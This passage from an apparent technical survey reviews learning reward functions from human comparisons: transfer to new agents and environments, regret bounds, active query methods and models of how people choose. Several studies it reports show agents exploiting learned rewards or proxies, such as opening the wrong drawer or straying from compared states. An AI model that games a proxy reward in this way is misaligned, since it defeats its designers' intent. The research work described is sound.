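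Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the guarantee covers only agents that optimise perfectly. They propose a family of distances that accounts for how the environment responds to actions and gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. Both approaches require knowing the true reward to compute the distance, so they are useful for benchmarks, but a user with a few hundred answers can't use them to check the result.

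### Penalties and fresh comparisons

The agents did badly because they left the states covered by the comparisons, so Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when an agent strayed. To detect straying, they trained a second network to distinguish states in the comparisons from states the agent visited. The agents learned to exploit the penalty too, and performance got worse. The researchers had trained the second network in advance and didn't update it, so a penalty that adapts to the agent might work better.

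The researchers also tried continuing the comparisons during training, which had stopped the endless rallies in Pong. After each stretch of practice, the program took ten new trajectories from the agent, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and refitted the reward. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted preferences almost perfectly, but the agent still did poorly at the task. This preliminary test shows that fresh comparisons don't reliably fix the problem, but it tried only one schedule, and a different number or timing of comparisons might have worked.

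### Ranking recordings instead of comparing random pairs

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks, each with a misleading clue. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, still water is a sign of success. But a reward function that gives higher scores for still water encourages the agent to stop anywhere.

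The method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks a new recording whose place in the list would reveal the most about the network's weights, then asks the user to compare it with a few others until its place is clear. That place also shows how the new recording compares with everything else on the list. When limited to 300 answers, the program used 150 for random pairs and 150 for the ranking.

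IMPEC had the highest average score on five of the six tasks, but its advantage over random pairs was statistically clear on only one. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, it failed twice and the plain method failed six times, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing individual pairs by information gain or volume removal did not reliably improve on random pairs on any task. Apparently, learning more about the network's weights did little to expose the misleading clue.

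More data helped the plain method here. It still failed occasionally with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 its results were as consistent as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, counting only IMPEC's 150 initial pairs, but it is five times if we count every question put to the user. IMPEC is more sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and produce many wrong comparisons. The researchers used synthetic answers with little noise.

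### Asking for a reason

Hwang and colleagues address the ambiguity more directly in their simulated cube experiments, where a stated reason helped the reward follow size instead of colour. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space the reward network uses to represent trajectories. The program splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. It then trains the network so that the first part accounts for the preference and the second gives both trajectories about the same reward. If the reason is size, colour should end up in the second part, where it can't explain the preference.

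People may not need to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the reward predicted 78% of answers correctly on the picking task after the colours swapped, compared with 82% with reasons for all of them. The plain model trained on the same two tasks predicted 60% correctly. Varying the wording of the reasons raised accuracy to 87%. In another test, the background colour indicated the preferred trajectory during training and then switched. Accuracy on two pushing tasks fell to 23% and 11% for plain rewards, but reached 79% and 90% for rewards trained with reasons.

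Giving a reason for a preference helps most when the reward has picked up the wrong feature. It might help the feeding robot less, because "the spoon is closer to the mouth" refers to the right feature, but if the spoon approaches from the front in every example, the network could still learn signed distance instead of absolute distance.

A person could also look for such errors by inspecting the learned reward. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) fits the reward as a tree of simple decisions and reports that the trees were often readable, even when the inputs were images. The person reading the tree would still have to notice that a rule is wrong.

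### Large reward models and the wrong drawer

A reward model that has seen far more behaviour might avoid these mistakes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general reward model for robots on more than a million trajectories. The model takes a video and a written instruction as input. A program generated its comparisons, for example by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one, or with a video of a robot following a different instruction.

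In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the reward model Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10 percentage points, but so did the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 2. After training with Robometer, a physical arm opened the wrong drawer in 24% of attempts, up from 8%.

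Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures were obvious ones in which the robot achieved little. It could barely separate the right drawer from the wrong one. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises an agent for moving away from its initial behaviour:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ before training, π(τ) is its probability afterwards, r is the learned reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When training changes the arm's behavior only slightly, outcomes that score above the overall average, on average, become more common. Before training, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts. If β is 1 and every attempt gets its group's average score, successes rise from 17% to 23% of attempts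 and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 18%.

A user could therefore check the learned reward before training. The robot makes 120 to 512 attempts, a person labels each one from video, and the program compares the learned reward's average for each kind of failure with its average for the attempts that failure could replace. In all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase. They made seven of those predictions before training.

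They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the images again and scores the new images, so opening the wrong drawer looks the same as doing nothing. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of attempts and succeeded about as often as those trained on the original scores. The fix works only if training happens in a simulator and the instruction names everything that matters.

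Labelling a few hundred attempts requires about as many answers from a single user as a typical set of comparisons, and it tests the reward on the agent that will use it. But the check covers only behaviour the agent already shows before training. If none of the early attempts included a spinning arm or a spoon behind the head, nobody could have labelled one.

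## Using a learned reward with a new agent or in a new environment

Checking a learned reward on one robot's attempts isn't enough if the user wants to reuse it, either to train a new agent in the same environment or in a different environment. A new environment can contain situations that no agent could have reached in the old one. Researchers have tested both kinds of reuse, mostly with synthetic labels.

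### Fresh agents on a frozen reward

McKinney and colleagues tested relearning on the simulated runner HalfCheetah and in small grid worlds. For HalfCheetah they collected 2,000 synthetic comparisons in 50 rounds, and the original agent practised between rounds for either 1 million or 8 million steps in total. For each amount of practice they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

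In this experiment, more practice helped the original agents but hurt the new ones. The researchers suspect that the mix of clips caused this, because the number of comparisons never changed. With 8 million steps, the original agent practised for 160,000 steps between rounds, and nearly all the clips it produced had a high true reward. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged more evenly from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues report average scores for the new agents but not how many failed.

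One of the grid worlds has two rooms joined by a gap in the wall, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The researchers learned each reward from 2,500 synthetic comparisons. They calculated the new agent's behaviour directly from the reward, so a failure couldn't come from bad luck in training the agent. When the reward was a single neural network, some new agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

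The original agents had spent most of their time in the inside room, so the comparisons rarely showed the outside room. The network receives each cell as a separate input, and if no clip includes a cell, the answers never adjust that input's weights. The cell's reward then depends largely on the random numbers the network started with. McKinney and colleagues call high values that arise in this way "reward delusions". If a cell outside has a falsely high reward that exceeds any reward in the inside room, the new agent goes to that cell and stays.

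Averaging five networks removed the problem, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the true reward inside is 10, and the learned rewards of 200 unvisited cells outside scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the 200 will typically be about 11, so the agent will go outside. If five networks make independent errors of this size, their average has a standard deviation of 1.8, and its highest value is about 5. Averaging adds no information about the outside room, but it makes extreme errors less likely.

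The original agents did equally well whether the reward used one network or five, so their performance did not show that one version was safer to reuse. In a simpler grid world with a single room, new agents did slightly better than the original ones, and extra training did not make them worse. Relearning failures therefore depend on the task as well as the method. McKinney and colleagues caution that a remedy that works in such small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

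### New agents trained on human answers

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained new agents on rewards learned from human answers. Their main example is Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the authors compared 148 pairs of clips, and a program fitted a linear reward with eight known features to those comparisons. The clips came from agents trained on a variety of rewards, so they showed both good and bad flying.

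Agents trained on the usual Bradley-Terry fit landed on the pad 50% of the time. With a different loss function, Soft-TAC, the figure was 70%, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The simulation's own reward gave 100%. Soft-TAC minimises

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \tanh\big(\alpha\,(R(A_i)-R(B_i))\big)$$

where n is the number of comparisons, yᵢ is 1 if the person chose clip A and −1 if the person chose B, and α sets how quickly the curve levels off. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction counts for at most 2 before averaging, so one slip can't distort the weights as much as it can under the Bradley-Terry loss.

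The 50% is an average of widely varying results. Muslimani and colleagues fitted ten rewards to the same 148 answers, changing only the random seed, and trained an agent on each. They report a standard error of 0.17, the value one would get if five of the agents always landed on the pad and five never did. The same answers therefore seem to have produced some rewards that worked and some that didn't. Part of the spread could come from the agents' training, but agents trained on the simulation's own reward succeeded every time.

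The formula for linear rewards gives a typical error of about 0.46 in the predicted reward difference when eight weights are estimated from 148 answers. A reward with this error can still predict most answers, but the error was evidently too large to guarantee a landing.

Writing the reward by hand was no easier. Eleven people who use reinforcement learning professionally tried to set the eight weights to match the same author's preferences. Five saw only the total reward their weights gave each clip, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the author's answers, and their agents landed on it 63% of the time. Participants changed the weights more than 40 times on average. On this task, rewards learned from 148 comparisons did about as well as those written by experts who saw the agreement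 score and, with Soft-TAC, significantly better than those written by experts who didn't.

Muslimani and colleagues also trained neural rewards for Hopper and for Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. They converted ratings from six or seven people into an average of 5,700 pairs per person for Hopper and 9,900 for Reacher. New Hopper agents earned about 1,000 points, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. In Reacher, where scores are negative, new agents averaged −23 with Soft-TAC and −31 with the Bradley-Terry loss, compared with −3.5 for the true reward. The raters did less work than the pair counts suggest, since 141 rated clips are enough to form 9,870 pairs. Even so, the rewards, each learned from one person's judgments, produced poor results.

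### How a small error can cause a large loss

Regret is the true reward an agent loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. A learned reward can have a small average error on the clips people compared and still cause large regret.

Suppose a robot's clips show three kinds of behaviour. In 10% of them it does the job perfectly, for a true reward of 10; in 89.9% it does the job adequately, for 5; and in 0.1% it does something useless, for 0. The learned reward matches the true reward for the first two but assigns 12 to the useless behaviour. Its average error is 12 × 0.001 = 0.012, and it orders at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But a robot that fully optimises it will choose the useless behaviour every time, giving a regret of 10, the largest possible.

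There is a limit on how bad this can get. Let ε be the average error on the clips, and let p be the share of clips that show either the best behaviour or the one the robot chooses, whichever is rarer. The robot chooses wrongly only if the learned reward underrates the best behaviour, overrates the chosen one, or both, and these two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. Each contributes to the average error in proportion to how often its behaviour appears, so

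$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

In the example, p is 0.001 and the limit is 12. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the average error would have to be 0.001 or less. If the useless behaviour appeared in one clip in a million, the error would have to be a thousand times smaller. Any fixed error above zero therefore gives no useful guarantee if the behaviour is rare enough. A low enough error does guarantee low regret, but how low depends on the rarest behaviour that matters, which the user doesn't know.

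If 300 comparisons show 600 different clips, there is a 55% chance that none of the clips includes the useless behaviour. The learned reward could then fit every answer and still rate that behaviour at 12.

A penalty for moving away from the agent's initial behaviour can limit the damage. Luo and colleagues' formula for such training, in which a smaller β means a weaker penalty, gives these results for the example:

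| Penalty | Useless behaviour | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| β = 1 | 6.5% | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 35% | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 97% | 11.9 | 0.3 |

The learned reward keeps rising while the true reward rises and then collapses. A moderate penalty helps a lot here, but someone who sees only the learned reward can't tell where to stop.

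*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that ordinary regression error is a poor measure of a reward model for language models. Training makes the agent's behaviour depend exponentially on the learned reward, which concentrates that behaviour where the reward is high. Errors there matter far more than their share of the original data suggests.

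One remedy is to refit the reward as the agent changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new answers, by giving each old comparison more weight if the current agent is more likely to produce its texts. This improved summaries and chatbot replies. In the example above with β = 0.5, the useless behaviour becomes about 350 times as common as before, so a comparison that includes it would count much more in the new fit. But if none of the comparisons includes it, reweighting can't help, and someone has to answer new questions.

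### Asking about the costliest mistake

Since regret is what the user cares about, a program could choose its questions to reduce regret directly. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, did this for robots that plan paths. Their robots minimise a cost, which is a weighted sum of features, so a cost is simply a negative reward. Suppose the robot plans path P, but the user's true weights are w. The regret is

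$$r(P, w) = \frac{c(P, w)}{c^*(w)}$$

where c(P, w) is the cost of P under the user's weights and c*(w) is the cost of the user's best path. If P costs 15 and the best path costs 10, the ratio is 1.5, so the user gets a path that is 50% worse than necessary.

The program takes two sets of weights that are both plausible given the answers so far and plans the best path for each. It then calculates a ratio for how bad each path would be if the other set of weights were true, and adds the two ratios. It multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two sets and shows the user the pair of paths with the highest result. If two very different sets of weights lead to the same path, the sum is 2, the minimum, so the program is unlikely to ask about them. A program that chose questions by information gain might still ask one to tell them apart.

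Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain, using ten questions and simulated users. On the driving task from the earlier studies, which has four features, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but both methods produced about equally good driving. When they added features such as acceleration and distance travelled, maximum regret performed better. After eight questions, about three quarters of its runs had almost no remaining regret. With information gain, progress nearly stopped after the sixth question.

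The questions chosen with maximum regret were also easier. On the four-feature task, simulated users gave the answer that matched their true weights 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information gain. When mistaking one path for another would lose a lot of reward, the two tend to look clearly different to the user, so the program gets easy questions without searching for them.

Wilde and colleagues then asked which kind of error best predicts how well learned weights will work in a new scenario. They took 40 simulated users, made 200 estimates of each user's weights, and planned driving for each estimate in one original scenario and five new ones, in which the other car started in a different place. An estimate's regret in the new scenarios had a correlation of 0.92 with its regret in the original scenario, but only 0.28 with the error in its weights. With the larger set of features,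 the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

Learned weights still transfer well if they are accurate enough. Estimates within about 11 degrees of the true direction gave no regret in any of the new driving scenarios. Beyond that, the error in the weights was a poor guide to how well the car drove, because some weights affect driving much more than others. A user who has answered only a few comparisons is therefore better off judging the behaviour than the weights.

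This was not true of a third task, in which a mobile robot crosses a building with 18 areas that the user wants it to use or avoid. With maximum regret, the robot found the right path after about five questions in nearly every run, while with information gain its average regret was still about 15% after eight. But when the robot was given a new start and destination, neither its earlier regret nor the error in its weights predicted how well it would do. Each weight in this task applies to one area, so the robot learns nothing about areas on the other side of the building from a question about getting from the entrance to the lift.

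So the method that learns one task fastest can fail to learn weights that the next task needs. Choosing questions by information gain wastes some on weights that don't matter in the current environment, though some of those weights may matter later. A program can avoid both the missing weights and the wasted questions only if somebody can say roughly where the robot will be used next.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a similar idea to training the agent itself, and shows that the way an agent is trained can make it fail in a new environment even when the reward is correct. If following a proxy earns full reward in 99% of the training environments and nothing in the other 1%, an agent that follows the proxy gets 99% of the best possible average. Training that stops slightly short of the best average may therefore settle on the proxy, and the agent could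 then fail completely in a new environment where the proxy and the goal usually differ. The paper proves that training to minimize the largest expected regret avoids this.

### Questions aimed at the new environment

Ellis and colleagues let the designer say which differences between rewards matter, including differences in an environment where nobody has compared anything yet. They argue that choosing questions by information gain yields the wrong ones in this case, because it treats uncertainty about every weight alike, even if a weight affects only a few trajectories, and ignores which trajectories are common in the new environment.

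The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two sets of weights behave alike where it matters. The program then chooses the question Q that maximises

$$\sum_{q}\frac{E_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{E_{w''}\big[P(q\mid Q,w'')\big]}$$

where q runs over the possible answers and the averages are over the current belief. To see what this means, imagine that the answer has arrived and the program draws two sets of weights at random from its updated belief. A good question makes these two likely to behave alike. By Bayes' rule, each draw brings in a factor P(q | Q, w) and a division by the overall chance of answer q. Averaging over the answers multiplies by that chance once, so one division remains. The program can therefore score every question using samples from its current belief, without working out a new belief for each possible answer.

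Suppose a robot is learning whether a user wants it to stay near or away from the sofa, and near or away from the stove. All four combinations are equally likely, and the user never makes mistakes. The robot will work in a new home that has a stove but no sofa, so let f be 0 if two sets of weights agree about the stove and −1 if they disagree. Before any question, two randomly drawn sets of weights disagree about the stove half the time, so the average f is −0.5. A question about either object has an information gain of one bit, but asking about the stove raises the average f to 0, while asking about the sofa leaves it at −0.5.

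Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first measures how well each reward predicts the answers implied by the other on a set of questions. The second compares the probabilities the two rewards assign to a list of trajectories, and the third uses EPIC distance, which ignores scale and shaping. The questions or trajectories should come from the new environment. Nobody has to compare them, but the designer needs examples from that environment, or at least a good simulation of it.

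The robot experiment uses a simulated arm that feeds a patient. The program learns the reward from questions about one model of arm, a Sawyer, and the reward has to work for another, a Jaco. The true reward is the negative distance between the end of the arm and a target position for the spoon, so the program only has to learn where the target is. The researchers drew 20 targets at random and used a program to generate the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward. All three versions of f beat information gain on all three measures of how well the learned reward matched the true one for the Jaco.

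This transfer is fairly easy because the target stays in the same place and the reward measures distance the same way for both arms, so a perfectly learned target would work for either. The tests also scored the learned rewards without training a Jaco arm on them. They show that the method can learn a few unknown numbers with fewer wasted questions, but not what would happen if the learned reward relied on a proxy that the comparisons didn't expose, such as the signed distance that misled the feeding robot in the earlier experiments.

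In a second experiment, with synthetic data, the reward was linear in 15 features, ten of which followed a different distribution in the new environment. A third used Reddit comments and simulated opinions about good writing, with a forum about pets' health as the original environment and one about philosophy as the new one. The new method did better in both experiments, again with simulated answers. In the synthetic data, every feature varied independently in the original environment, so no feature could have been a proxy for another.

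In their introduction, Ellis and colleagues write that they beat the best earlier method by "up to 85%" in learning rewards that transfer. They don't say which measure or experiment the number refers to. The measures have different scales, so an 85% improvement in EPIC distance would mean something quite different from an 85% improvement in log-likelihood. The paper also doesn't link the figure to the number of questions or to behaviour, so it isn't evidence of 85% fewer questions or 85% better behaviour.

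### Tests with human answers

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 learn a reward from people in one scenario and then test it in another. Robotics researchers still typically collect new comparisons for each new task, as *PrefO2O* (2026) points out. It proposes starting from a reward trained on earlier tasks, as Hejna and Sadigh do, but without collecting any new human answers.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) prepare for new environments by varying the environment from one question to the next. Their program draws several plausible but clearly different sets of weights and plans the best path for each. It calculates which pair of paths would give the most information, then changes the environment and repeats the process. For a delivery robot, it might replace grass with gravel on part of a route, and for a robot arm, it might rearrange the objects on a table. The person sees the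 most informative pair from all these attempts. Changing the environment can separate features that always go together in one town, such as short routes and asphalt.

In simulation, the learned rewards had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the true ones on all three tasks. For a method that used questions about its current best guess in a fixed environment, the correlation levelled off at about 0.6. An earlier paper on the same method, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), also tested the learned rewards in new grid worlds and on new street maps, where they performed better than rewards from previous methods.

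Tung and colleagues then had 25 people answer six questions per task. The learned reward's median correlation with the true reward was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the streets. With random paths in random environments, the medians were 0.75 and 0.57. These correlations are high for six answers, but the researchers had told participants to want to avoid passing over electronics in one task and crossing asphalt in the other, and had chosen the "true" weights themselves.

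Those weights make a high correlation easier to reach. In the street task, the weight for asphalt is −5 and the next largest is −2. If all five features varied equally in the test, a reward that only penalised asphalt would have a correlation of 0.91. The median participant's learned reward had a lower correlation than that. The researchers also ran the rewards on physical robots, but the reported scores measure only how closely the two reward functions match, not how much better the robots behaved.

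Merker and colleagues used a similar design with 12 people. Participants learned four objectives for a robot carrying coffee, such as keeping the mug upright, and then answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Telling them which feature the robot was unsure about improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer. But the program scored each reward in the same scene where people had made the comparisons, so the study did not test transfer.

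Merker and colleagues use a simulator because a real robot can't safely perform arbitrary trajectories. A real robot would need a filter that blocks dangerous ones, so people would compare only acceptable behaviour. The researchers cite evidence that rewards learned from such data score unacceptable behaviour too highly. A simulator can show a robot spilling coffee on the user, but the learned reward then has to transfer to the real robot.

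Muslimani and colleagues come closer to a full transfer test in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They learned rewards from drives by 19 cars, then trained agents to drive all 552 cars in the game on the same track. To learn a reward for fast driving, they labelled 1,429 pairs by lap time and fitted a single weight, for progress along the track. Fitting with Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0, and the resulting agents averaged 271 seconds a lap. Fitting with Bradley-Terry gave a weight of only 0.5, because labels that the reward couldn't explain pulled it down, and those agents averaged 278 seconds. With 118 more pairs, they learned two weights that made the agents drive aggressively or timidly.

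The rewards clearly worked for cars that weren't in the data. But the labels for fast driving were based on measured times, and those for driving style on counts of events such as collisions. The researchers had also chosen the relevant features in advance and fixed the weights on all the others. With only one or two weights left to learn, there were few ways for the reward to fit a proxy instead of the intended behavior.

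Reward weights that predict people's choices well can also fail when a robot acts on them over a longer period. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted weights to demonstrations rather than comparisons, using 900 recorded instants in which pairs of people drove next to each other. The researchers tested them on pairs of drivers who were not in the training data, but still had to change several weights by hand for the vehicles' planner. Fitting weights to single instants can't reveal problems that develop over a whole drive, such as two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides or spinning on the spot, and comparing short clips could miss them too.

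None of these studies had people express their own wishes in one setting and then judge the resulting behaviour in another. There is therefore much less direct evidence that a user's reward transfers than that it works where the user taught it.

### Preferences that change with the situation

Even perfectly learned weights won't transfer if the user wants something different in the new situation. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who lets one car merge, gets annoyed at having to brake, and blocks the next car that tries.

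Suppose a calm driver gives speed a weight of 0.5 and distance to other cars a weight of 2, and the same driver in a hurry reverses the two. Clip A is faster than clip B by 1 unit but closer to the other cars by 1. The driver picks A 18% of the time when calm and 82% of the time when hurried. If the driver answers equally often in each mood, they pick A half the time overall. A program that fits a single set of weights to these answers then predicts that the driver has no preference, which is wrong in both moods, and more answers would only increase its confidence in that prediction.

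Basu and colleagues therefore learn one set of weights for each mood, plus a third set that predicts which mood an experience will put the driver in. In each question, the person first watches a traffic situation meant to set the mood, then chooses between two clips that continue it. The chosen clip leads into another choice between two clips. The answers can show whether being cut off in one clip changes what the person prefers in the next.

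In simulation the program recovered both sets of weights, but the weights for changing mood took longer. The simulations with noisy answers used 2,000 questions, each with two choices, even though there were only two moods and five features. That is far more questions than one driver would put up with.

The human study did not find the mood changes. The program started from an estimate based on 50 general questions, then learned from ten drivers. Each driver's two sets of weights were almost the same, with average rewards that differed by 6% to 12%. Drivers preferred the driving that these weights produced to driving from altered weights, but the traffic they had just seen didn't significantly affect which of the two sets they preferred. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for different styles, and that a simulator may not make anyone angry. The problem they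 describe is plausible, but their data don't show that one fixed set of weights was too simple for these drivers.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) attribute some changes in a user's preferences to context rather than to a change in values. A person may always care about safety, but a robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. Their program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the features to the context. It learns to make the stove-distance feature vary strongly with distance when the stove is hot and stay constant when it is off.

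To teach this, the person compares two states at a time and picks the one in which the robot does better on a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. For example, holding an empty mug near the laptop is better than holding a full one there. The person can also answer that the two states are the same, so the program learns which differences don't matter. The program can then reuse the adjusted features for any user or task that weighs the same features differently.

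In simulated tests with a robot arm, the program first received 100 synthetic answers about features. It then needed about a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as other methods to learn a new reward equally well, and was up to 15% more accurate when it had only five to ten comparisons. The other methods also received 100 answers in advance, so the comparison is fair. However, a user who wants only one reward would still have to provide most of those answers. In another study, 12 people taught the program their own preferences this way. They disagreed about how context should matter, so one person's adjusted features may not suit another.

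Nobody has to tell the program which parts of the situation matter, but those parts have to be among its inputs and vary across the comparisons. If the stove was off in every state the person compared, the answers would fit both a robot that keeps its distance from a hot stove and one that reaches across it.

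## Whether people's answers mean what the model assumes

Even when the comparisons vary in all the right ways, a program can learn the wrong reward function if it makes the wrong assumption about how people choose their answers. Nearly all the methods so far assume that people compare the total reward within each clip, which *SP3O* (2026) describes as still the usual assumption. People may instead judge where the agent is heading, or how well it is doing given where it started. The program can then learn the wrong reward function even if they answer every question carefully. Simulated noise doesn't cover this possibility, because it usually represents someone who follows the assumed rule but sometimes makes mistakes.

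### Total reward and regret

The total-reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip scored by the sum of the reward r over its steps:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{A} r - \sum_{B} r\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall the clip's regret. Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could still collect from state s onwards. If every action has a predictable result, a clip that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T has

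$$\text{regret} = V(s_0) - \Big(\sum r + V(s_T)\Big)$$

This is what was possible at the start, minus what the agent collected and what it can still collect. A clip that contains only the best actions has a regret of zero. The regret model is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car starts out safe and drives at the wall until a crash is unavoidable, but the clip ends before the crash. In clip B, the car starts out heading for the wall and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −4 for a crash, −1 for a scrape and 0 for everything else.

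| Clip | Best possible from the start | Reward in the clip | Best possible from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drives at the wall | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| B: escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The total-reward model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, because A contains no damage. The regret model gives B a 98% chance.

The models agree when both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, because the starting values cancel and there is no later reward. In the 2017 driving study, both clips started from the same scenario but stopped after five time steps, so people could still have been judging where the car would go next.

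### What unlimited answers would leave open

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers from someone who follows the regret model are enough to determine which behaviour is best. The total-reward model has no such guarantee.

The total-reward model has a problem with tasks that can end early. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move until it arrives. Adding 2 to the reward for each move turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the best plan is now never to arrive. But the change adds 6 to every three-move clip, so the total-reward model predicts the same answers as before. The regret model's predictions do change, because different actions are now best. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may be part of the reason many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, make all episodes the same length.

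Another problem is that comparisons based on total reward may not show which choice is better if people never make mistakes. For example, a bet with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 is better on average than a safe option worth 0, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. Someone who judges by totals ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing with either prize, so their answers can't show whether to bet. Someone who judges by regret prefers taking the bet when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and prefers refusing it when the prize is 9.

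### Fifty people and a delivery van

To test which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants on Mechanical Turk a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either ends the game. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers gave participants these values in dollars and told them to maximise profit.

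Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The other 50 gave 1,812 answers.

Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could calculate both models' predictions for every pair. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses are roughly equivalent to assigning every actual answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 56%, respectively. Regret predicted the answers better than total reward, but neither model predicted them well. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary clips.

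A more flexible model that weighted the three parts of regret separately reached a loss of 0.55. In that model, the value of the starting position counted about half as much as in the regret model. Allowing for some completely random answers, as Christiano and colleagues do, didn't improve any of the predictions.

The researchers then split the answers into equal parts and fitted a reward with six features to each part. When each part had about 180 answers or more, both models always led to behaviour that scored above 0.9, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best behaviour scores 1. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model passed 0.9 more often than the other model.

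This suggests that a few hundred answers can make up for a poor model of the person, but the result depended on which pairs people saw. The researchers collected the answers in two stages. With only the 1,437 answers from the first stage, the total-reward model scored −12.7, far worse than random moves. The regret model could learn the penalty for moving from the same answers and scored 0.999. The researchers added the second stage to help the total-reward model, partly by including pairs in which one clip ends early. Removing just those pairs brought its score back to −12.7. The total-reward model therefore learned more from 180 answers with the right mix of pairs than from 1,437 without it.

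The regret model's advantage was less clear when the researchers used the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true reward. The model usually did as well or better, but the difference was not statistically significant for any number of answers.

The regret model is also harder to use because the program has to estimate the best possible behaviour for every reward function it considers, which is manageable on a small grid but much harder for a robot. In simulation, fitting the regret model to answers that followed total reward worked less well than fitting the total-reward model to answers that followed regret, so wrongly assuming regret may be the worse mistake.

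### When people are wrong about what comes next

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often have false beliefs about the environment. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure. They would then prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A program that has the correct map of the grid and uses the regret model would infer from this preference that there is a large reward on the left.

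Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by

$$\sum r + \hat V(s_T)$$

where V̂ is the reward the person expects after the clip, rightly or wrongly. The program learns r and V̂ together, so the mistaken belief about the left edge goes into V̂ and the reward stays on the treasure. Similarly, a chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because that usually leads to a win. With this model, a program can learn to reward winning rather than capturing queens.

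One method provably recovers a person's goals if those goals fit a reward function and the person judges each clip by the future they imagine following it. It also worked in simulations where the simulated people had mistaken beliefs. But the program has to learn a second function from the same answers, so it may need more answers.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's answers closer to the model instead of improving the model. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered towards basing their answers on total reward or regret.

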